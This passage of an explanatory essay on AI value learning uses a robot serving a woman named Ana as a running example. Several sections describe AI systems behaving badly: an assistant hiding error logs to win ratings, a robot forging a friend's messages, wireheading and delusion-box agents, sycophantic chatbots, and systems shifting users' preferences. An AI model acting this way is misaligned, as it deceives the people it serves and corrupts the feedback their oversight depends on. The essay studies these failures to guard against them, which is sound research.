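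*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal version of this. A person has a set of features that she cares about. Her "ontology" is a function λ that takes a course of events ξ and gives the extent to which each feature is present in it. Her "reward object" R gives how much she likes each feature. The value of the course of events to her is then

G(ξ) = the sum over all features ω of λ(ξ)(ω) × R(ω).

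Suppose a morning has 0.9 of the flavour of coffee and 0.5 of alertness, and Ana likes these features to degrees 4 and 10. The morning is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.6 to her. A system that knew how much she likes each feature but described the morning only as molecules couldn't calculate this without λ. The paper treats λ as an idealisation that the person herself may be unable to compute, so the system can't always get it by asking her.

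Some of Ana's concepts may also each correspond to several of the chemist's. When she asks for strong coffee, she might mean coffee with a dark, roasted taste or coffee with a lot of caffeine. She may never have needed to distinguish the two, but a dark roast can taste strong without containing more caffeine than a light one, and facts about the coffee can't determine which she meant.

### Finding a taste in a brain

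The experience reading seems to avoid these problems. If Ana only wants the taste of coffee, her utility depends on something that exists, unlike a ghost, and that she observes directly, unlike the stranger's happiness.

But the system, unlike Ana, has to find the taste in a brain that it describes in terms such as electrical signals and blood flow. Suppose it finds two patterns of activity that occur whenever she drinks coffee. One is the taste and the other is her belief that she is drinking coffee, but the system can't tell which is which because they occur together on ordinary mornings. It could find out by giving her the tea-based copy and telling her what it is. The pattern that still occurs should be the taste, because she would know she wasn't drinking coffee.

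Even this leaves some cases open. Suppose the system can stimulate her brain to produce nearly the same taste pattern, with slightly different timing. Would that taste like coffee to her? The obvious test is to try it and ask her, but she could also say "yes" if the stimulation had only changed how she describes tastes.

Identifying the relevant experiences is harder when a preference is about those of other people or animals. Someone who wants as many pleasant experiences as possible, wherever they occur, needs a way to tell which physical systems have them, and there is no generally accepted way to do this. Theories that ground all values in pleasant and unpleasant feelings require the same test. The experience reading therefore makes the pointers problem smaller in a case like coffee, because the learning system has fewer variables to find and Ana can report on them, but it doesn't remove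 the problem.

### Trusting a model better than one's own

Demski's 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* separates several difficulties. One, which he calls the problem of amplified values, is that people can't evaluate their options well, so we need to say what it would mean to evaluate them better by their own standards. Another, the compressed pointer problem, is how to give a machine the goal of helping someone get what she wants before it has a full description of what that is.

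The difficulty closest to Ana's case is a mismatch between concepts, which Demski illustrates with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes low mood, bad sleep and other symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI might understand all the symptoms and the links between them but have no variable for depression. If people ask it to get rid of depression, it shouldn't try to convince them that depression is gone, and it would do badly if it replaced its detailed model with theirs.

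One answer is to find the most faithful translation between the two models and have the AI pursue the translated goal. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on a bad one. He prefers to start from the perspective of the person who wants help. She has to believe that the AI's estimate of depression tracks the truth rather than her own estimate. People can believe this about an expert. If a psychiatrist had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression, most people would trust the psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed someone was over their own.

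This works well for Ana's alertness. She might accept that a test of her reactions measures her alertness better than her own feeling does, so the robot could use the test without sharing her concept of alertness. But this approach depends on her beliefs about the robot. If she trusts the robot for bad reasons, it can meet Demski's condition and still get her alertness wrong.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, objected in a review of *The Pointers Problem* that people don't have one fixed model of the world, because they learn and somehow keep their values as they do. In her proposal, a person has a loose basic model with states S₀ and a reward r for each state. Every more detailed theory of the world has its own states S and an interpretation map ι from S to S₀. The reward for a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)).

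For example, Ana's basic model might contain only the states "awake" and "drowsy". A medieval theory of humours and a modern theory of brain chemistry would each have a map showing which of their states count as being awake. If she switches from the first theory to the second, the map changes, but r stays the same. This explains how someone could value being awake before anybody understood the brain. It doesn't help if S₀ includes a state for a ghost that has no place in any good theory, because the basic model never changes. Kosoy also leaves open what a system should do when two theories predict the same observations but lead to different rewards.

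### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a more ambitious plan in 2019. He argues that behaviour alone can't show what someone wants. Ana's choice of coffee fits a person who wants coffee and reasons well, but it also fits a person who wants tea and reliably picks the wrong drink. Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out the second. He therefore looks for preferences in the mental models that people use when they think about their options. In outline, the plan has four steps:

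1. Find the person's "partial preferences". Each one compares two imagined situations that differ in a single respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Short hypothetical questions can bring them out, provided that the questions don't talk her into something new.
2. Find out what the concepts in her mental models refer to, by checking which features of the world they help to predict.
3. Extend each preference to cover situations she hasn't considered, give it a weight, and add the weighted preferences together.
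4. Let her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, change the weights.

Suppose Ana prefers drinks that have a roasted flavour (weight 4), are natural (weight 2) and are cheap (weight 1.5). Real coffee has the flavour and is natural, so it scores 4 + 2 = 6. The tea-based copy has the flavour and is cheap, so it scores 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. If Ana also wishes she were less fussy about what is natural, and this halves the weight for natural drinks to 1, real coffee scores only 5 and the system should buy the copy.

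The calculation depends on knowing what "natural" means. Armstrong notes that the concept has no clear meaning outside familiar cases, and suggests judging by the features we associate with it, such as being healthy, traditional and non-polluting. The copy might be healthy and non-polluting but hardly traditional, so it would get a partial score for being natural. He would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where these features no longer occur together as they usually do.

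Charlie Steiner objected in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) that much of the difficulty lies in the second step. He thinks human values appear only at a narrow level of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. Training an AI only to predict people will push it to describe them in finer detail, where there are no values to find. The level of abstraction also affects what a value implies. The same medical treatment could today suit both someone who wants to be "healthy" and someone who wants to keep her organs in their present condition, but the first might be happy to become a cyborg, while the second would refuse.

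A commenter replied that people's brains also encode the world differently, yet travellers can learn the values of people abroad reasonably well. Steiner answered that travellers do this by learning which concepts the locals use. Someone who saw only a snippet of a foreigner's behaviour and couldn't talk to him would do much worse, and Steiner thinks many value learning schemes put the AI in that position. The commenter also suggested asking people about invented cases where the possible interpretations predict different answers, such as the crossed drinks in the coffee example. Steiner doubted that people's answers would be reliable for situations far from ordinary life. That doubt seems fair for cases on the scale of a galaxy, but too pessimistic for everyday ones like the coffee example.

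Armstrong says his method constructs a utility function rather than discovering one that was already there, and that several constructions might be acceptable. He also expects that people who are told "this is what you really prefer" will often answer "no".

### When a concept has two heirs

Armstrong's later work is about what to do when a concept breaks down. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of heat. People once had a single idea of what it meant for a day to be hot or cold. That idea has since split into temperature, as physicists define it, and the feeling of heat, which psychologists and neuroscientists study. Neither is the one true meaning of the old word. "Flavour" has split in the same way, into a property of the drink and the taste Ana experiences.

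He and his colleagues tried this on pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face had the word "sad". A system could therefore learn to sort the pictures by expression or by text. When it is later given pictures in which the expression and the text disagree, it should detect that its old category is now ambiguous and produce both interpretations. Unlabelled pictures can be enough to show where a category might split, but a person still has to say which interpretation she wants.

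If Ana can't say, Armstrong suggests a compromise that gives each interpretation diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of the scores. Suppose one plan scores 9 if she wants the taste of coffee and 1 if she wants real coffee beans, while another scores 5 either way. Both plans total 10. With natural logarithms, the first gets 2.2 + 0 = 2.2 and the second gets 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2, so the system chooses the second. Armstrong calls this a placeholder, and it doesn't work when exactly what is good under one interpretation is bad under the other.

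He concludes that there is no true essence of human value for a machine to find. That seems right for concepts like heat, but some translations are still better than others. If a robot takes "coffee" to mean any brown liquid and brings Ana gravy, it has made a mistake on every reasonable reading of the word.

Mistakes can be harder to spot when the whole system of concepts is consistent. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example with two sets of number concepts, one labelled in English and the other in Latin. The two sets match consistently, even though the concept labelled "unum", Latin for one, functions as zero and the concept labelled "nulla" functions as one. People can correct this by testing how each concept behaves and swapping the labels, but they might not think to do so if they only checked that the two sets matched.

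### Which concepts are safe to translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Suppose Ana and the chemist each have two cups from the same well-stirred pot, and make the same predictions about them. Each uses a latent variable to explain what the cups have in common. The theorem involves two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent variable, one cup gives us no further information about the other.
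- **Redundancy:** either cup is enough by itself to work out the latent variable.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a "natural latent". Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can determine the temperature from any sizeable region, and once you know it, the details of regions far apart are independent. If Ana's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable the chemist could use that satisfies mediation.

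The chemist's variable must capture everything the two cups have in common. Ana's variable can be read off either cup, so the cups share it, and the chemist's variable must determine it. The converse also holds. The chemist could use the complete contents of either cup as his variable, since each satisfies mediation. If Ana's variable must be a function of his whichever he uses, she must be able to work it out from each cup alone.

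The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most of the flips were heads, then does the same again. The two answers usually match. The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her first answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

How bitter the pot tastes to Ana should translate well, because she can judge it from either cup. She can't tell from the coffee itself whether her host made it specially for her, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this concept will translate, at least with these two cups. The theorem also doesn't cover ghosts if believers and the AI make different predictions. Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents don't always exist, and that where they do, people and machines still have to find out which words refer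 to them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the work on natural latents for having too few detailed examples and connecting the mathematics too loosely to real concepts.

Some evidence suggests that translation is often possible in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already divide up the world much as adults do. *SEMASIA* (2026), which presents a large collection of internal representations from image models, notes that items close together in one model are often close together in another. However, two models can have similar representations that both differ from Ana's.

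*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models in particular should have concepts close to people's, because they learn from human writing and so copy the compressed model of the world that people use rather than the physical world itself. If so, a language model would have concepts of ghosts and coffee without anyone having to derive them from physics. This is a good reason to hope that language models share common human concepts, but it helps less with working out what one woman means by "strong".

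Others expect larger gaps between human and machine concepts. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), people and machines each have some concepts that the other lacks. Even when they seem to share a concept, such as whether a piece of text is positive or negative, the machine's version may differ from a human's in ways that two humans' versions would not. The paper proposes inventing words for concepts on either side and using them to control machines. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) looks at models that predict how scenes develop, whose internal states have no built-in vocabulary. It proposes turning those states into separate symbols before interpreting them, so that any pattern in the symbols comes from the model and not from the people interpreting it.

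A new word might be practical for a household robot. Ana and the robot could agree on a name for the drinks she would accept instead of coffee, and she could correct the robot whenever it brought her something the name didn't cover.

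## Raising the feeling without delivering the outcome

Ana can correct a robot only when she notices its mistakes. If the robot's reward depends on how pleased she seems, a mistake she never notices doesn't lower its reward. The robot can please her without bringing about what she wanted. It can give her false evidence, produce pleasure in her directly, or change what she likes.

### A cup of coffee and a loyal friend

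Suppose the coffee has run out. The robot could serve Ana the tea-based copy and call it coffee. It could give her a pill that produces the same taste and alertness as coffee. Or it could serve her sweet tea with a biscuit every morning until she likes tea better than coffee.

If Ana cares only about the experience of drinking coffee, the copy gives her everything she wanted. She may still object to the lie, especially if she paid for real coffee or is allergic to an ingredient, but that objection isn't about the drink. The pill is fine too, as long as she doesn't miss drinking from a cup. Changing her taste is less clearly fine, even if she cares only about the experience, because she wanted the taste of coffee and now gets the taste of tea. That gives her what she wanted only if she was after enjoyment of any kind.

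Suppose Ana wants her friend Leo to be loyal, and he has started passing on her secrets. The robot manages her messages, so it could delete the ones that would reveal this and write warm ones in his name. It could also give her a drug that makes her feel loved, or spend months persuading her that loyalty is childish. In all three cases, Ana ends up content while Leo keeps passing on her secrets.

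Suppose that feeling she has a loyal friend is worth 3 to Ana, and actually having one is worth 7.

| | Value of the feeling | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Leo is loyal and she believes it | 3 | 10 |
| Leo is disloyal and the robot hides it | 3 | 3 |
| Leo is disloyal and she knows it | 0 | 0 |

A robot that counts only the feeling treats the first two rows as equally good. The table leaves out what Ana could do if she knew about the betrayal, such as confronting Leo, no longer confiding in him or spending more time with other people. Without these options, hiding the betrayal would seem better, since the robot can't make Leo loyal and 3 is more than 0. But if telling Ana gave her a 40% chance of ending up with a loyal friend, it would be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to her, which is more than 3. She may also want to know the truth for its own sake.

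AI researchers use the term **wireheading** for when a system raises a signal of success directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to indicate. The name comes from an experiment James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats neglected to eat because they kept activating a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. A robot can wirehead people, and it can also wirehead itself. For example, if a camera measures how often Ana smiles, the robot could tape a photograph of her smiling over the lens.

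### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of artificial agent would fool themselves in this way. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of its environment. The environment sends an observation o′, the box applies a function d that the agent has chosen, and the agent receives

o = d(o′).

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent can then reprogram it to show whatever it likes. Ring and Orseau considered four agents:

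- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations. It sets the box to show the maximum reward all the time.
- A goal-seeking agent has a goal that its designers defined by what it observes. It sets the box to show the goal being reached.
- A prediction-seeking agent gains utility by predicting its next observation correctly. It sets the box to produce something easy to predict.
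- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. It doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, they worked out how confident it has to be that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, if we generously assume that a world without a box would always give the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

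P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that normally gets half the maximum reward has to be more than 67% sure that the box exists, and one that normally gets 90% has to be more than 91% sure. So doing well at the intended task might delay the switch but wouldn't prevent it, since Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can become as sure as it needs to be by exploring.

They also considered what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box gets full reward as long as its code stays intact, so its best strategy is the same as that of an agent that only tries to survive. A robot with a photograph over its camera might therefore be useless and also have a reason to stop Ana from removing the photograph.

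These arguments are informal and concern idealised agents that no real computer could run, so we can't use them to estimate how often real systems will behave like this. But they show that an agent can wirehead without malfunctioning. Three of the four agents use the box because it gives them exactly what their designers told them to maximise.

### Utility functions over a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy based on how he cares about his own dogs. When they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. His judgement depends on his mental model of the dogs, not on what he can see at that moment. Because he wants them to be well, he also wants to avoid delusions about how they are.

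In his proposal, an agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then calculates utility from the states in that model. If h is everything the agent has observed and done, and z is a possible history of the environment, the utility of h is

u(h) = the sum over all z of P(z given h) × u(h, z).

In one example, the environment has three switches that follow a regular pattern, except that one of them breaks the pattern 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the switches and earns 1 point whenever it correctly states the position of the third. It could use a delusion box to make the two visible switches appear to be in any position, but then it would lose track of the pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is right 95% of the time when it watches the real switches and 50% of the time when it uses the box. Using the box would lower its expected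 score, so it doesn't use it.

Hibbard notes that he argues from examples and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents. He also notes that an agent that had learned the pattern would have no reason to keep watching if the pattern never went wrong. A third limit he mentions is that the designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in that model. This is a version of the pointers problem. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion, so defining utility over states of the world doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid it.

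Ana's case raises a further difficulty because her feelings are also part of the world. Suppose the robot's utility depends on whether she feels that she has a loyal friend. The robot then has no reason to cover its own camera, because it needs accurate information about how she feels. But it still has a reason to forge messages from Leo, because they really do make her feel better. Hibbard's remedy gives the robot no reason to keep Ana well informed, so to protect her, the utility function would have to include whether Leo is loyal.

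### Feedback from people who see only part of the result

Engineers usually train the system on people's ratings instead of writing such a utility function by hand, and people can rate only what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what can go wrong when the training method assumes that raters see everything.

Let G(s) be the true value to the rater of a course of events s. She sees only part of s, so she has to guess the rest. Write G_obs(s) for the value she expects, averaged over everything that she thinks could have produced what she saw. With enough of her comparisons, training favours a system that makes the average of G_obs as high as possible. Her rating can be wrong in two directions:

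overestimation = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues compare the trained system with one that really does best by G. They define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained system causes more overestimation on average, and it looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification:** the trained system causes less underestimation on average, but its true performance is worse.

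They prove that if the trained system looks best but isn't, it must show at least one of these failures, provided that the best system doesn't also look best and that the same events always look the same to the rater. How good a system looks equals how good it is, plus overestimation, minus underestimation. So if the trained system looks better than the best system but is actually worse, it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

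In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time and that success is worth 10. A failure with an error message is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try, so she values an empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

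| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on her ratings would teach the assistant to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation. Hiding them would improve its ratings unless she thought that more than five in six empty logs concealed a failure.

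Too much suspicion causes the other failure. If successful installations normally leave no message and the rater distrusts silence, the assistant learns to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

This theory also explains why a lie about coffee can be harmless when a lie about a friend's loyalty is not. If Ana cared only about what she observes and feels, the true value of events would depend only on the part she has access to, so G_obs would always equal G and neither error could occur. The tea-based copy fits this case as long as her rating accounts for everything she will experience, including a sleepless night. Leo's loyalty doesn't fit, because the friendship's value to her depends on what he does behind her back.

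One remedy is for the training method to account for the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations where ordinary training failed, and the modified method produced the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine what the rater wanted. The method also requires information about what the rater believes about the things she can't see, which is hard to determine for a real person.

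### Chatbots that please their users

A clear real example is **sycophancy**, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users excessively. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

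The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small group of users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well.

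In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people later regret, but it would help much less if someone stayed satisfied for years because of a false belief she never corrected.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that sycophancy was widespread across 11 leading models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a 2025 version of the paper, they report how the models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other members had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

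In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. One of the researchers told the Associated Press that making the chatbot's tone more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference (ScienceAlert, *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*).

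People who are told they are right may believe it, and rate the answer highly because they think it is accurate. The increase in trust supports this explanation. If so, they did want good advice, and overestimated how good the advice was. Another possible explanation is that people want to feel validated more than they want good advice. To separate the two, researchers could tell people beforehand that one chatbot will take their side whatever they did, and then let them choose which chatbot to use.

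*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models sycophancy as a sampling problem, which helps explain how agreement can act as false evidence. Suppose Ana is 60% sure that Leo was to blame for an argument. She asks a chatbot three times, and it agrees each time. If she treats the replies as independent, and each as twice as likely if Leo was to blame, her odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, so she becomes 92% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with her whoever was to blame, its replies contained no information, and she should still be 60% sure.

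Other recent studies have found similar patterns in ratings. In one experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with several versions of a chatbot and rated each version on five-point scales. The version designed to be objective scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, which may partly explain the difference.

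*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) covers the case closest to Ana's friendship with Leo. It reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one study that lasted three weeks. Sycophantic chatbots immediately gave people the kind of emotional support they usually get from close friends and family. By the end of the three weeks, people were nearly as likely to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask those close to them, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. This suggests that a system providing the feeling of friendship may also make people enjoy their actual friends less.

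Most of the earlier evidence came from training experiments. Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024) as detailed evidence that training on ratings from people with limited information or time can produce deceptive behaviour. In the same year, Williams and colleagues found that chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users could learn to manipulate the most vulnerable users while treating the others normally. Since then, the GPT-4o update has shown that user ratings can contribute to a similar problem in a widely used product. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 have also measured how sycophancy affects real people.

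### Changing what people like

A system can also make its task easier by changing the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues studied this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the usual mathematical model of a learning system, the reward for each step is fixed. In theirs, the reward is

R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s is the situation, a is the system's action, s′ is the next situation and θ describes the person's current preferences. Because θ can change in response to what the system does, the same event can get one score before the change and another score afterwards.

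Suppose Ana now values a cup of coffee at 6 and a cup of tea at 4. The robot can serve her coffee for ten mornings, or it can first get her to value tea at 9 and coffee at 2 and then serve her tea for ten mornings.

| Plan | By her present preferences | By her preferences at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her taste alone and serve coffee | 60 | 60 |
| Change her taste and serve tea | 40 | 90 |

A robot that goes by her present preferences serves coffee, while one that tries to get the highest score from her at the end changes her taste. Neither rule works well in general. Following a person's present preferences would stop a system from helping them outgrow those preferences, even if they wanted to. But following their later preferences rewards the system for successfully manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for, and found that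 each could either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

One of the cautious rules requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Changing Ana's taste fails this test, because her current preferences give tea only 40. But doing nothing always passes, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that the rule would therefore often recommend it.

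Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should control that influence. They describe preferences as having several layers, from immediate wants and practical goals to a person's identity and values. In their model, the system's actions and the way it presents them can affect the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs. The system tries to improve her well-being over time within five limits:

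- It shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- She should still approve of what happened when she looks back at the end.
- It shouldn't move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

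These limits prevent some of the shortcuts better than others. If the robot persuades Ana that loyalty is childish, she may approve when she looks back, because by then she no longer cares about loyalty, so the limit on influence has to prevent this. But Kanwal and Tran's formula adds up each day's distance from her expected preferences. A lasting shift of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total every day, or 3 after a month, so a small change that she is glad of could eventually break the limit.

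The limit on false beliefs also has a gap. If Leo betrays Ana while the robot is working for her and the robot says nothing, her belief that he is loyal goes from true to false, which breaks the limit. But if he betrayed her before the robot arrived, she was already wrong about him, and the robot's silence doesn't make her belief any less accurate. Kanwal and Tran say a system may also help reduce such errors, but their formula doesn't require it.

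The paper presents the model as a starting point and doesn't test it on people. It leaves many choices open, including how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. Still, it seems right to judge a change in someone's preferences as a separate effect, instead of counting it as a success whenever she ends up satisfied.

### Norms for assistants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for a general-purpose assistant. They call a group of views "preferentist", including the view that an AI system is aligned with someone if it satisfies her preferences as well as possible. They object that preferences change and can conflict across contexts, which makes it unclear what satisfying them would mean. They propose that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected.

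The role of Ana's assistant might come with norms such as telling her what is in her cup, not forging messages and not giving her drugs without her consent. A rule against deceiving her would protect her on either reading of her preferences, so the robot could follow it before working out which reading is right. If she cares only about taste, she loses very little, because the robot can still offer her the copy under its real name.

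A preferentist could answer that these norms have authority because people want assistants to follow them. Ana wants her friend to be loyal and her messages to be genuine. A robot that forges the messages is failing to satisfy her preferences, not satisfying them too well, because it has mistaken her ratings for her preferences. The preferentist could add that norms can be oppressive. If other people negotiated a rule that assistants must always serve real coffee, Ana could reasonably ask why it should apply in her kitchen.

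This answer seems right about forged messages, because the outcome reading already explains what is wrong with them. It is weaker when the robot can change Ana's preferences, because someone then has to decide whether her present or later preferences count, and her preferences may not settle this. But norms also leave gaps. A norm of serving people what they order doesn't determine whether a beanless drink counts as coffee, so the robot still needs to know what Ana cares about. A sensible design would probably use norms to limit how the robot may influence her, and her preferences to choose among the remaining options.

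### Insisting on the real thing

So far the robot has given Ana the feeling when she wanted the outcome, but it could also make the opposite mistake. If she cares only about taste and there is a perfect copy in the cupboard, the robot wastes time and money by driving across town for real beans. If she asks for the copy and the robot brings real coffee because it has decided that she deserves it, it is overriding her choice.

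The same can happen in conversation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of the discussions analysed were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour, roughly as many as expressed serious concern. Some users valued ChatGPT as accessible therapeutic support, and others compared its validation to established psychotherapy methods. Some of these users may have been wrong about what was helping them. But someone who wants comfort after a funeral hasn't asked for an assessment of how she treated the person who died, and a chatbot would be wrong to give her one.

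We can compare the two errors with a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the experience reading is true of a particular preference. If the robot insists on the real outcome when the person only wanted the experience, the cost is a. If it substitutes the experience when she wanted the real outcome, the cost is b. Insisting has an expected cost of p × a, and substituting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b. Substituting is therefore better only if

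p > b / (a + b).

For coffee, the two errors might be about equally bad. With a = b = 1, the robot should serve the copy if it is more than 50% sure that Ana cares only about the experience. For Leo's loyalty, wrongly substituting might be 50 times as bad as wrongly insisting. With a = 1 and b = 50, the robot would have to be more than 98% sure before substituting.

The robot could reach 98% for drinks with a couple of crossed questions, but this would be much harder for friendship. Few people care only about feeling that their friends are loyal, so p starts low. Ana also can't compare a loyal friend with a perfectly disguised disloyal one the way she can compare two cups. And if the robot wrongly serves her the copy, she may find out and complain, but if it successfully hides Leo's betrayal, it could be wrong for years without getting any evidence of its mistake. This is another reason to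 give b a high value.

Insisting on the truth can sometimes be the worse error. Suppose a man with dementia asks every evening when his wife, who died years ago, is coming home. Telling him she is dead makes him grieve as if for the first time, and he forgets by morning. If his carer sets a at 20 and b at 5, the threshold falls to 5 / 25 = 20%. The carer may still have good reasons not to lie, but could comfort him or talk about his wife without saying she is on her way.

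The robot can often ask instead of guessing. Suppose asking always produces a correct answer but carries a loss of 0.2 in time and annoyance, and the robot is 90% sure of the experience reading. For coffee, serving the copy has an expected loss of only 0.1, so it isn't worth asking. When b = 50, the expected loss is 0.9 from insisting and 5 from substituting, so the robot should ask. It can't ask Ana whether she wants to know about Leo's betrayal without revealing the betrayal, but on the day she sets the robot up, it could ask whether she would want to hear bad news about her friends.
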